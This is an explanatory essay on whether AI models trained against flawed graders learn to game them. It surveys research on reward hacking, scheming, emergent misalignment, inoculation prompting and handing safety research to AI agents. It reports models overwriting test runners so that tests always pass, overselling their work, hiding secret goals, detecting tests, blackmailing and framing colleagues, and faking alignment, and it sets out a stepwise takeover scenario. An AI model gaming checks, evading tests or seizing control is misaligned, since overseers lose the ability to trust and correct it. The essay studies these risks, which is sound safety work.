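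Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing for this carry-over by training models on various proxy tasks, then evaluating them on research problems that people solved after the models' training data ended. If training on predicting experimental results consistently made models better at designing experiments, and training on other proxies didn't, a developer would have some reason to prefer that proxy for unsolved problems. But the evidence would still come from problems that people managed to solve, which may differ from the ones they can't.

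Developers can also look for warning signs during training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning tasks with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards that didn't use correct answers. In models that generalised, the training reward rose for a long time, along with performance on other tests. Models whose reward levelled off quickly had mostly memorised. A developer can spot an early plateau without knowing the right answers, but a slow rise doesn't prove that the model is learning the intended skill.

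### Does honesty carry over too?

Even if the ability to do research carries over, the tendency to do it carefully and report it honestly may not. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests from scientists, the share of assessments that flagged overclaiming ranged from 6.4% to 68.2%, depending on the model. This share didn't track overall quality. It was 9.7% for one GPT-5.6 model and 32.6% for Claude Opus 5, which scored almost the same overall.

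Rewarding true answers to checkable questions is an obvious way to train honesty, but a model can earn the same reward by predicting what the checker believes. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or incorrect and never makes a mistake. A model that learns to say whether each program works gets full marks, and so does one that learns to say whether the engineer would think it works. The two first disagree when a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, and the second model calls that program correct.

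In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for highly capable models that always choose the best answer by the measure they have learned. If the evaluator makes mistakes outside training, even perfect feedback in training can produce a model that gives the answer the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every model that maximises its reward will copy them.

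The first result shows that such a model is possible, but not how likely it is. It assumes that training doesn't favour any of the models that do equally well, whereas real training may well produce one kind more easily. Honesty could be easier to learn because it doesn't require modelling the evaluator, but language models already know a great deal about what people believe. The proof also covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal activity.

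The most encouraging experiment is in *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025). They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking flights only on one expensive airline, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When asked directly, the model always denied having a secret goal if it hadn't had the extra training. The trained model nearly always admitted the goal, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't.

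This is a big step from admitting a mistake about school-level facts. But the secret goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report what it could read. A model that has misjudged an experiment has no such text to read. After the training, the model also pursued its secret goals as successfully as before. It had learned to admit to them when questioned, which would help an auditor who knew to ask, but the experiment didn't show that it would volunteer a failure in its final report.

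OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make such reports routine. After its main answer, the model produces a confession that reports whether it broke instructions or took shortcuts. The confession earns reward only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds. In the four-probability model, an admission normally lowers the chance of acceptance from *c* to *d*, but an admission made in a separate confession doesn't.

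Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that a version of GPT-5 trained this way confessed much more often in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as impossible problems. It also warns that confessions may become less reliable if developers use them to train bad behaviour away. Somebody or something still has to judge whether a confession is true, so on work nobody can check, developers have to hope that the habit of confessing carries over.

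Training on checkable tasks can also teach dishonesty if one of the possible answers can't be checked. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked small models whether programs contained bugs. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program failed, which a computer could confirm. Tests can never fully confirm the answer "correct", so the researchers always rewarded it. A model could therefore always earn a reward on a buggy program by bluffing that it was correct.

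If a bluff gets a reward of *b*, and an honest attempt gets *r* with probability *p*, honesty has the higher expected reward when *pr*/*b* is above 1. In a bug-finding task, one model found a valid failing input 73.5% of the time. If both rewards are 1, the expected reward is 1 for bluffing and 0.735 for honesty. Raising the reward for a confirmed bug to 1.5 raises the expected reward for honesty to 1.10. In seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school maths, no run above the threshold collapsed into bluffing. But developers can set the reward for bugs too high, and at a ratio of 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

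Better ability made honesty easier to sustain. In the harder logic puzzles, the model's honest attempts succeeded 66% of the time at first, and the reward scheme put the ratio at 0.92. Runs that used this scheme from the start fell to 4–15% honesty and ended no higher than 47%. When the researchers first trained the model with rewards only for answers it could prove, its success rate rose to 77%, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. The model then stayed at least 67% honest under the original scheme. Honesty survived because it had begun to earn more reward than dishonesty, so the experiment doesn't show that honesty would last on tasks where it earns less.

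### What happens to the tasks left out

A developer who leaves fuzzy tasks out of training gives up some ability. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the loss was about 26 to 31 points of win rate in conversation. Gains in conversation kept growing with more chat prompts, whereas 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in maths and code. The loss on research or strategy could be larger, because those tasks have less in common with exam questions, but nobody has measured it, and it would be hard to measure for the same reason that the tasks are hard to grade.

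The model may also put little effort into fuzzy tasks because it was never rewarded for them. A model that has learned to do good work in general will try on these tasks as well, but one that has learned to do what graders reward has no particular reason to try when there is no grader. Both kinds of model behave alike on well-graded proxy tasks. Leaving fuzzy tasks out of training also doesn't guarantee that the model won't game them, because bad habits learned from flawed proxy tasks can spread.

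Companies are unlikely to accept much loss of ability on work that customers pay for, so a partial version of the approach seems more realistic. A developer could keep training directly on fuzzy tasks that people judge well, such as ordinary writing, and withhold reward only where human judgement is systematically wrong. In Yin's experiment, training on a mixture of maths and chat kept nearly all the gains in maths and most of those in conversation. It is hard to tell which tasks people judge well, though, because people don't notice the errors they all share.

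Another compromise is to reward the checkable parts of a hard-to-evaluate task. In *K-Bench*, the best models already used a computer competently and wrote readable answers, but lost points on scientific judgement. They differed in whether they checked their sources, whether their claims matched the files they had produced, and whether they reported any mismatch. A program can count many of these checks, so a developer could reward them without judging the science. But this could do harm if, for example, the model learned to run many checks and ignore the results.

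## What motivations does training select for where the gap stays open?

Companies will probably keep rewarding some work that their graders misjudge, because customers want that work done. On those tasks, gaming the grader keeps its reward advantage through thousands of rounds of training, which strengthens behaviour such as disguising failures. That behaviour can come from quite different motivations. A model might disguise its failures out of habit, to get reward, or to be deployed unchanged so that it can pursue some other goal later.

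### Motives that survive training

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, predict a model's motivations from how reinforcement learning affects its cognitive patterns, their term for any computations in the model that affect its actions. Patterns that lead to well-rewarded actions gain influence over the model's behaviour, and others lose it. A pattern can be as narrow as a tendency to pick up litter when litter is in view, or as broad as a desire for high reward. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the model expects to lead to a particular result. This includes patterns as simple as a tendency to close every bracket.

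One example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, and therefore the reward. The reward determines which patterns still have influence when the company deploys the agent, and that influence can lead to other outcomes, such as long-term power. An agent could want any of the outcomes in this chain.

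Suppose one of ten tests is wrong, so a correct program fails it, and the reward model gives higher scores to summaries that leave out a program's weaknesses. For simplicity, let the reward be the share of tests passed plus the summary's score, which is between 0 and 1.

| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working software and a frank summary, as intended | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
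| To pass every test | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| To pass every test and write impressive summaries | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| High reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Power after training | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The intended motive earns the least reward. A fitness-seeker wants high reward or something close to it, such as a good score from the reward model or a place in the deployed model. A schemer wants power later. The agent in the middle row need not want either reward or power. It has one habit for tests and another for summaries, and together they happen to earn full reward.

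These three agents behave alike in training but could behave very differently afterwards. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever seems likely to earn reward, while a schemer would look for ways to gain power. An agent driven by a mixture of habits is harder to predict, and might behave much as it did in training.

Some motives also lead to high reward only while the agent lacks a shortcut. An agent that wants a high number in the training logs will do well-rewarded work if that is the only way to raise the number. If it learns to edit the logs, it gets what it wants without earning any reward, so training stops strengthening the motive.

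### What breaks the tie

Reward can't distinguish between motives that earn the same amount, so the outcome depends on which one training produces most easily. A desire for reward applies to every task, whereas a mixture of habits needs one for each kind of task. When a model has no habit for a new task but can work out what the grader rewards, training strengthens the general motive. But a company might use so few grading methods that a few habits would be enough. Habits are also faster, because the model doesn't have to reason from a goal to an action.

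Many long-term goals lead to scheming, so if training picked goals roughly at random, schemers would outnumber fitness-seekers. But a schemer also has to keep track of why it wants reward and when to stop pursuing it. It never needs to stop during training, so it may lose this extra reasoning and become a model that simply wants reward.

Nobody has measured how strong these effects are. The intended motives also have advantages, since developers describe them at length in training documents and models learn from a great deal of human writing about decent behaviour. The intended motives could therefore keep most of the influence while a few bad habits earn the missing 0.3, much as in a helpful model that oversells its work.

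### How the advantage could favour schemers

A model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to game its training if it understands its situation and expects to gain from deployment. When gaming earns more reward than honesty, training therefore shifts influence from honest motives to all motives that lead to gaming, including those of schemers.

Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes another route, through the developers' own choices. A company tries out changes to its training and keeps the ones that produce models that behave well in use. If its graders still reward gaming, the most successful model is one that games the graders in training and behaves well, or seems to, when people use it. Schemers fit this description because, outside training, they try to look as good as possible so that people will trust them.

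Suppose 100 training runs produce 90 models that game openly, 8 honest ones and 2 schemers. The company's checks reject nine in ten of the open gamers and none of the others, which leaves 9 open gamers, 8 honest models and 2 schemers. The checks raise the share of honest models from 8% to 42%, so they are clearly worth having, but they also raise the share of schemers from 2% to 11%. With a larger reward advantage, the 100 runs might instead produce 96 open gamers, 2 honest models and 2 schemers. After the same checks, honest models and schemers would each make up about 15% of the remaining models.

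Better checks don't necessarily distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that cares only about reward on the present task should reveal itself by accepting, if it believes the offer. A model that wants to be deployed should refuse, and so should most schemers. If developers keep training until no model accepts, they may get honest models, but they may also get models that care more about deployment or have learned to distrust such offers. A company in a race is strongly tempted to do this, because the alternatives are to deploy a model it knows to be misaligned or to fall behind.

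Removing the reward advantage would raise the honest model's reward to the level of the others, but it wouldn't lower the schemer's. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly argue that grading an agent's individual steps instead of its results weakens selection for models that will do anything to get a result, but not for schemers, because a schemer will satisfy whatever standard the grader applies. To select against schemers, developers need some evidence that a schemer can't fake, perhaps from the model's internal activity.

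### Does learning to cheat change anything else?

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment on this in November 2025. They told models about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, through training documents or hints in the prompt, then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to misbehave on unrelated tests by cooperating with malicious people, sabotaging safety research and faking agreement with their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

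None of that wider misbehaviour had earned reward, so selection alone doesn't explain it. Golechha, Black and Bloom suggest in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) that a model goes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If so, the effect depends on what the model has learned to associate with cheating as well as on how much reward cheating earns.

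Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Cheating appeared reliably in most set-ups, but wider misalignment didn't. In the runs that relied on training documents alone, the models that learned to cheat gave misaligned responses about 6–13% of the time on average. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a human colleague. One model did this 65% of the time. The researchers had tightened the original grading, which had counted some confused or garbled answers as misaligned.

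In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail. In the four-probability model, this means *s* is zero and gaming has close to its largest possible advantage. In runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in the others, it became more misaligned on a set of tests that included blackmail and framing a colleague.

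A third team got nearly the opposite result. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wide variety of coding tasks without telling them about any cheats. The models found many on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, which let it pass tasks that the researchers had expected to require separate cheats. Yet training produced essentially no misalignment on the tests from Anthropic's study. The cheating had no wider effect even when the researchers told the models during training that it was evil.

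The models did cheat more on unfamiliar tasks, but they tended to try the first exploit they came up with and then stop. In a maze task, they could have searched the computer's files for the code that calculated their reward, but they rarely did. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, but not a general drive for reward. The result suggests that rewarding many different cheats doesn't necessarily give a model a general goal, at least in training runs like these.

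The documents and hints could explain the difference between the results, because they may teach a model to see cheating as a single trait that belongs to bad characters. Jose and Stastny gave their model hints and Yudelson and Ivanov did not. But the teams also used different models and tasks, and Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that they may not have trained for long enough. Both of their models can become broadly misaligned, since they did so when trained to imitate insecure code.

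All four experiments used crude cheats on programming tasks. Most writing about AI would describe deleting a test as cheating. But a model that learns to leave a weak result out of a research summary may not associate this with being bad, since people do it constantly. That makes a sudden spread of bad character less likely on hard-to-evaluate work, but the habit could also grow without obvious warning signs.

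### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

If the problem comes from how the model interprets cheating, developers can try to change that interpretation with inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", then leave it out afterwards. The model still learns to cheat, but because the instruction allows it, the model doesn't learn to disobey.

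Jose and Stastny report that inoculation was the most reliable remedy MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. It also worked in Jose and Stastny's own experiment, where the inoculated models cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, however, saw no clear benefit. In a single set of runs with their smallest model, inoculated versions had the worst results on two tests.

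Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how inoculation can hide misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then behaved well in ordinary tests, but gave misaligned answers under some innocent instructions, such as being told to be direct and honest. These instructions had no such effect on the original model.

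In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts rather than by imitating another model's text. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. When later given the exact prompt again, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions about 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's false answers. Two similar prompts had no effect. The hidden misalignment may therefore be smaller in real training, but developers should test for it with prompts that resemble the training.

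Inoculation also leaves the reward advantage unchanged. Anthropic has used it in training its models, and Greenblatt observes that it did not eliminate their overselling. Redwood Research raises a more speculative worry in its later analysis of fitness-seeking. Inoculation lets a model earn reward for cheating while keeping its other values intact, which is also how a schemer protects its goals. A model inoculated throughout training might learn this as a general strategy. Redwood still considers inoculation promising, preferably combined with some carefully graded training that doesn't use it.

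### How hard does training push?

A reward advantage matters less if training tolerates models that earn less reward than they could. Carlsmith calls this tolerance "slack". For example, a firm with a lot of slack lets people take long lunches as long as they make some money, rather than firing anyone whose profits fall behind. The honest agent in the coding example earns 1.6 out of a possible 1.9, so it would survive training with enough slack.

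Carlsmith doesn't find slack very reassuring, because it makes a model's motives harder to predict and doesn't favour honesty over any other motive that earns less than the maximum reward. He would prefer less slack and more predictability. That makes sense if the rewards are good. But if they systematically favour gaming, slack may be the only thing that lets an honest model stay honest, so it is more useful when earlier training has already made the model mostly honest.

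Earlier training may strongly affect which motivations a model ends up with. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward, and training can't reward what a model never tries. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that tries a crude cheat early on, loses reward for it and never discovers a subtler version that would have worked. They expect such influences to weaken as companies do more reinforcement learning.

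Jose and Stastny tested whether earlier training could protect a model from becoming misaligned when it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in AI training. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Other documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences did have the intended effect once the model learned to cheat. Earlier training can evidently shape what a model learns from reward, but adding an association may be much easier than removing one. Companies train on their own guidelines at a far larger scale, which could work better.

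Gameable tasks may also make up only a small part of training. If gaming has an advantage of 0.24 on 5% of tasks and none on the rest, it raises the average reward by 0.012. But a model that games only those tasks loses no reward on the others, just as the simulated therapist gained by flattering only the users who rewarded it. A small share should therefore do more to limit how widely the habit spreads than to prevent it from forming.

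Dubiński and colleagues found something similar with imitation. They trained GPT-4o on examples that were 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22% of the time when the prompt asked for the answers in a format that resembled code. The ordinary examples had confined the misalignment to certain contexts without removing it.

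### From seeking approval to taking control

Some researchers think that a persistent reward advantage could eventually lead AI systems to take control from people. Greenblatt's essay draws on two earlier accounts of how this might happen. In Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), companies automate more and more of the economy with systems that score well on measures people can understand. The measures increasingly diverge from what people value, and the systems meant to detect problems become corrupted too. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) focuses on a model that learns to pursue high ratings and eventually seizes control of the ratings.

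Together with Redwood's 2026 analysis, Cotra's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Graders reward work that looks good, and the model comes to want reward or apparent success.
2. Developers train it on longer projects with real consequences, so it learns to care about how its work will look weeks or months later, and perhaps to tamper with the evidence.
3. Developers notice some misbehaviour and train against it. This removes the careless cheating and leaves the more patient kind.
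4. The model becomes able to control whatever determines its reward, and people are the main threat to that control.
5. It takes control and stops people from taking it back.

Current models do oversell their work, which gives the early steps some support. The last step is the weakest, because a model that could take control might not want to. If a model wants a high score on today's task, its developers can easily give it one. It may not care about tomorrow's task or its other copies' scores. If reporting earned reward, a copy that monitors the others would have a reason to report them. A model that cares only about the present also has little reason to hide its misbehaviour for years, so developers would probably get some warning.

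Redwood shares some of this scepticism but doesn't find it conclusive. People are unpredictable, and a sufficiently capable model might think it safer to guarantee its reward by force than to rely on them. Much depends on how large the model thinks its task is. It probably couldn't take over the world while writing one program, but if developers keep training it while it works and reward it for the success of a whole project, it may treat months of work by many copies as a single task. Redwood also doubts that models capable of taking over would still be fitness-seekers, partly because AI systems may by then be designing their successors' motives directly.

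Other routes to losing control don't require a reward-seeker to become ambitious. If one copy adopts a long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it a very ambitious task, it could pass the goal on through shared notes or memory. Something like this happened when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" for a time, a persona that spread through what it read. An ambitious copy, or a person, could also recruit the others by promising them reward, which would be as easy for an attacker to provide as it is for the developers. Because these routes need only one ambitious copy, they are harder to rule out than a takeover by models that want only a good score.

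## What happens when hard-to-check work, such as safety research, is handed to AI?

Relying on AI work that looks better than it is can harm people, even if no model ever seeks power. The risk is especially serious in AI safety research, because developers use its results to decide whether to deploy the next, more capable model.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which a company uses AI agents to do more and more of this research. The agents study and test the model that will replace them. Agents and people then combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its own successor. At first, people choose the research questions and weigh the evidence. Later, the agents do most of this, and people act more like a funding body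 reviewing the work it funds.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that agents with no hidden aims could produce a convincing but wrong assessment, leading the company to deploy a dangerous model in the belief that it is safe. The plan could also fail because the agents sabotage the research or because nobody finds a way to make the new model safe, but they set both possibilities aside. In the second case, the company would at least know that nobody had found a way.

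### Errors that survive review

Training agents on reviewers' approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss, so a fall in the number they find can be misleading. Suppose agents write 1,000 research reports, of which 150 contain an obvious error and 50 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 140 and miss 60. The developers then train the agents on the reviewers' verdicts until only 10 reports contain an obvious error, while 50 still contain a subtle one. Reviewers now find 14 errors instead of 140 and may conclude that the research has become far more reliable, although the number they miss has only fallen from 60 to 46.

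Reviewers may also miss errors that people wouldn't make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the agent's prose might reveal the test even if the file name didn't. A human reviewer probably wouldn't think to check for that.

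Such an error can enter the safety assessment without anyone lying. Suppose the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well in all 500 trials. The agent reports the results accurately, and the reviewer confirms that the code runs and the statistics are right. The assessment then counts the results as strong evidence that the model is safe. If the test becomes standard, researchers will use it to choose later training methods, and the flaw will affect that work too.

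Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often this would happen, and they acknowledge that many of the errors in current models' research are fairly easy to catch. Human research also contains undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect more of them in AI research after review, but they offer no measurements.

### When sound studies share an assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new model isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how models behave, for example that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, none of the ten papers is good evidence that the model isn't scheming.

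Overlap between studies can greatly weaken their combined evidence, as with the four findings about the business plan. Suppose each of ten studies favours "safe" by odds of 2 to 1, and "safe" and "unsafe" seemed equally likely beforehand. If the studies are independent, the odds multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, but if all ten reinterpret the same finding, the odds stay at 2 to 1.

| How the ten studies are related | Combined odds in favour of "safe" | Chance that the model is unsafe |
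|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| Separate experiments with one doubtful assumption in common | about 10 to 1 | 9% |
| Reinterpretations of one finding | 2 to 1 | 33% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. Suppose a safe model passes every study. An unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing them all because the shared assumption is wrong, and otherwise passes each one independently with probability 4/9. It therefore passes any one study with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5, so each study alone still gives odds of 2 to 1. But it passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (4/9)¹⁰, which is just over 0.1, so together they give odds of just under 10 to 1. More studies of the same kind would never raise the odds above 10 to 1.

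These studies can all fail at once, even though a check for overlap might not cause alarm. For an unsafe model, the correlation between any two results is only 0.11. By the formula that Hossain and colleagues used for panels of graders, the ten studies would be worth five independent ones, which gives odds of 32 to 1. Those odds are still more than three times too favourable, because an average correlation doesn't capture the possibility of all the studies failing together. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated.

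Research by AI agents may share more assumptions than research by people, because copies of one model have the same weights and training. In the experiment where agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels, Wen and colleagues found that agents left to choose their own directions soon concentrated on a few. Giving each agent a different starting direction prevented this and led to better results. This suggests that a hundred papers by such agents could contain much less independent evidence than a hundred papers by rival laboratories, although converging on methods isn't quite the same as making the same mistakes.

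Existing ways of combining evidence help only partly. Engineers who assess other dangerous systems sometimes draw a network that shows which claims depend on which, then calculate probabilities from it. This works only for dependencies they know about. An AI agent could simplify the calculation by picking out a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its choice.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could review more carefully. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. But if the original papers all relied on the same false assumption, repeating it in the new studies would make those conclusions easier to predict, so developers couldn't detect the error from a high score.

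### Why measurable work may advance faster

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a measurement such as a benchmark score has improved. In "normal science", they also ask whether an experiment was informative and how to interpret it, but they can test their answers with further experiments or mathematics. In "conceptual research", which includes much of philosophy and long-range forecasting, they have to rely mostly on thinking and arguing. Safety research includes all three kinds, while research on making models more capable includes a lot of "number go up" work.

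Agents are already good at the measurable part of safety research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten known faults, such as sycophancy or deception, in small models. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and kept improving their scores on several benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

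The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers made proposals. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released.

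Chen and colleagues argue that this work is fairly safe to delegate because a benchmark determines whether a method works, rather than a fallible person. That removes one source of error, but people still have to decide what to measure and how closely. The agents' chosen methods made the small models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the check for lost abilities because the drops were within its margin of error. The agents also tended to propose similar methods, and on sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic one.

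If nobody has built a benchmark for a fault, the agents have no score to improve. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each attempt to fix them would need a long and expensive test. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that safety could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *can we safely automate alignment research* adds that companies can ultimately measure capability by the revenue it brings in, while measuring safety depends on human judgement that may be faulty.

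In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike is less worried about this, partly because decisions that require research taste currently take up very little of a safety researcher's time. But those decisions will take up a larger share as agents speed up everything else. Suppose judgement takes 5 hours of a 100-hour project, and agents do the other 95 hours of work twenty times as fast. The project then takes 5 + 4.75 = 9.75 hours, and judgement takes more than half of that time. A company that wants to go much faster has to rush the judgement or delegate it too.

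### What the hopeful arguments depend on

Leike's best-known reason for optimism is that evaluating research is easier than producing it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) supports this with figures from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

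This is weaker evidence than it seems. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees that chose at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they share a bias. Leike's essay acknowledges that evaluation is sometimes hard, as with nutritional supplements. Customers can't tell what is in them without laboratory equipment, so poor products often flood the market. The essay also leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, as when someone has to judge a program without running it because it might be dangerous. Deciding whether a powerful model is safe before deploying it is much the same problem.

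Leike argues that if safety research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the others. Carlsmith's essay suggests, as a partial answer, that people also judge a colleague's work by what they know about how the colleague produced it. A manager's checks may catch a programmer's innocent mistakes but not deliberately hidden bugs. Such checks are enough if the manager has reason to trust the programmer. People usually have less evidence of this kind about an AI. A model trained on approval may have learned to exploit its reviewers' weaknesses, so its work needs stricter checks than a colleague's would.

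Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful, and proposes automating experimental safety research first. People have a good record of evaluating experimental science, and experiments on AI models are faster than those in most other fields. Agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on methods such as debate and on how skills and honesty carry over to new tasks. For example, researchers who can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not 3 could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which would give them some idea of how far to trust it on level 3. The findings from such experiments would help researchers automate the conceptual research they can't test directly.

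The step to level 3 still depends on judgement, because nobody can check whether the pattern continues. Carlsmith also accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since it requires fitting different kinds of evidence together. Experiments can improve parts of the assessment without showing that the whole assessment is right. Carlsmith expects companies to work hard on similar evaluation problems in fields such as biology, for commercial reasons, but warns that the solutions could come too late for safety research.

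More attempts can make up for some lack of judgement. Leike suggests letting agents try many ideas, including ones that a researcher with better taste would reject, and having them replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication is good at weeding out lucky results, but it helps much less when every run shares a false assumption. For example, if the model recognises that it is being tested, the test will give the same misleading result every time.

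Science has often corrected its mistakes, such as the belief in the aether. But Bowkis and colleagues note that progress isn't steady, so most of the work in a field could be wrong at any given moment. The belief in the aether put nobody in danger, and an error in capability research may waste a training run, after which the researchers can try again. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, however, the company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

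Safety researchers do get some feedback of this kind from today's models. Leike says that several models released in the first half of 2025 hacked tests, lied or were willing to blackmail people in experiments. Anthropic then made some fairly simple changes to its training, and in its own tests, its models' harmful behaviour as agents fell almost to zero. Developers could learn from these failures because the models were too weak to do catastrophic damage and people could still read and understand the models' work. Leike agrees that many current methods won't work the same way once that is no longer true.

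### Options for handing work over

A company could delegate only the parts of safety research that it can check, such as writing code and improving benchmark scores. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) describes versions of this in which people trust AI completely on some tasks and keep others, such as strategy, for themselves. The main drawback is delay, because every project has to wait for people to make the remaining decisions. The two kinds of work also can't be fully separated, because technical work such as automated red teaming involves judgement too.

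Researchers can use finished projects to test whether agents are ready for more. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes and code from a project completed after its training data ended, then comparing how well it and human researchers continue the work. This tests judgement directly, but each project supplies only one case, and rare mistakes take many cases to detect. An agent that makes a critical mistake in 2% of projects has a 36% chance of completing 50 without one. Finished projects also can't include the most important case, in which people relied on a very powerful model and learned whether it was safe.

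Experts can measure how reliable other reviewers are. Carlsmith proposes asking physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce recent string theory results with help from an AI that has never seen those results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Experiments like these would estimate *c*, the chance that a reviewer accepts bad work, and show which review methods reduce it. But the experiments take time from specialists, who are already scarce, and can't reveal mistakes that the specialists would make themselves. Planted errors may also be easier to find than errors that remain after an AI is trained on reviewers' approval.

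Slowing the handover would give researchers time for all of this. Redwood Research considers it very risky to rush into handing safety work and major decisions to AI, even if the AI isn't scheming, and would much prefer to gain more time. But a company that waits may fall behind less careful rivals, and other dangers, such as terrorists misusing AI, continue during the delay. If gaining time isn't possible, Redwood thinks the best option is probably to hand over to models only slightly more capable than the work requires, since these are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme.

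Redwood's author estimates that AI models would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks after a handover, given perhaps a month's lead over rivals. This assumes that, when the handover starts, the models already do good work on open-ended problems where people can't effectively check the results.
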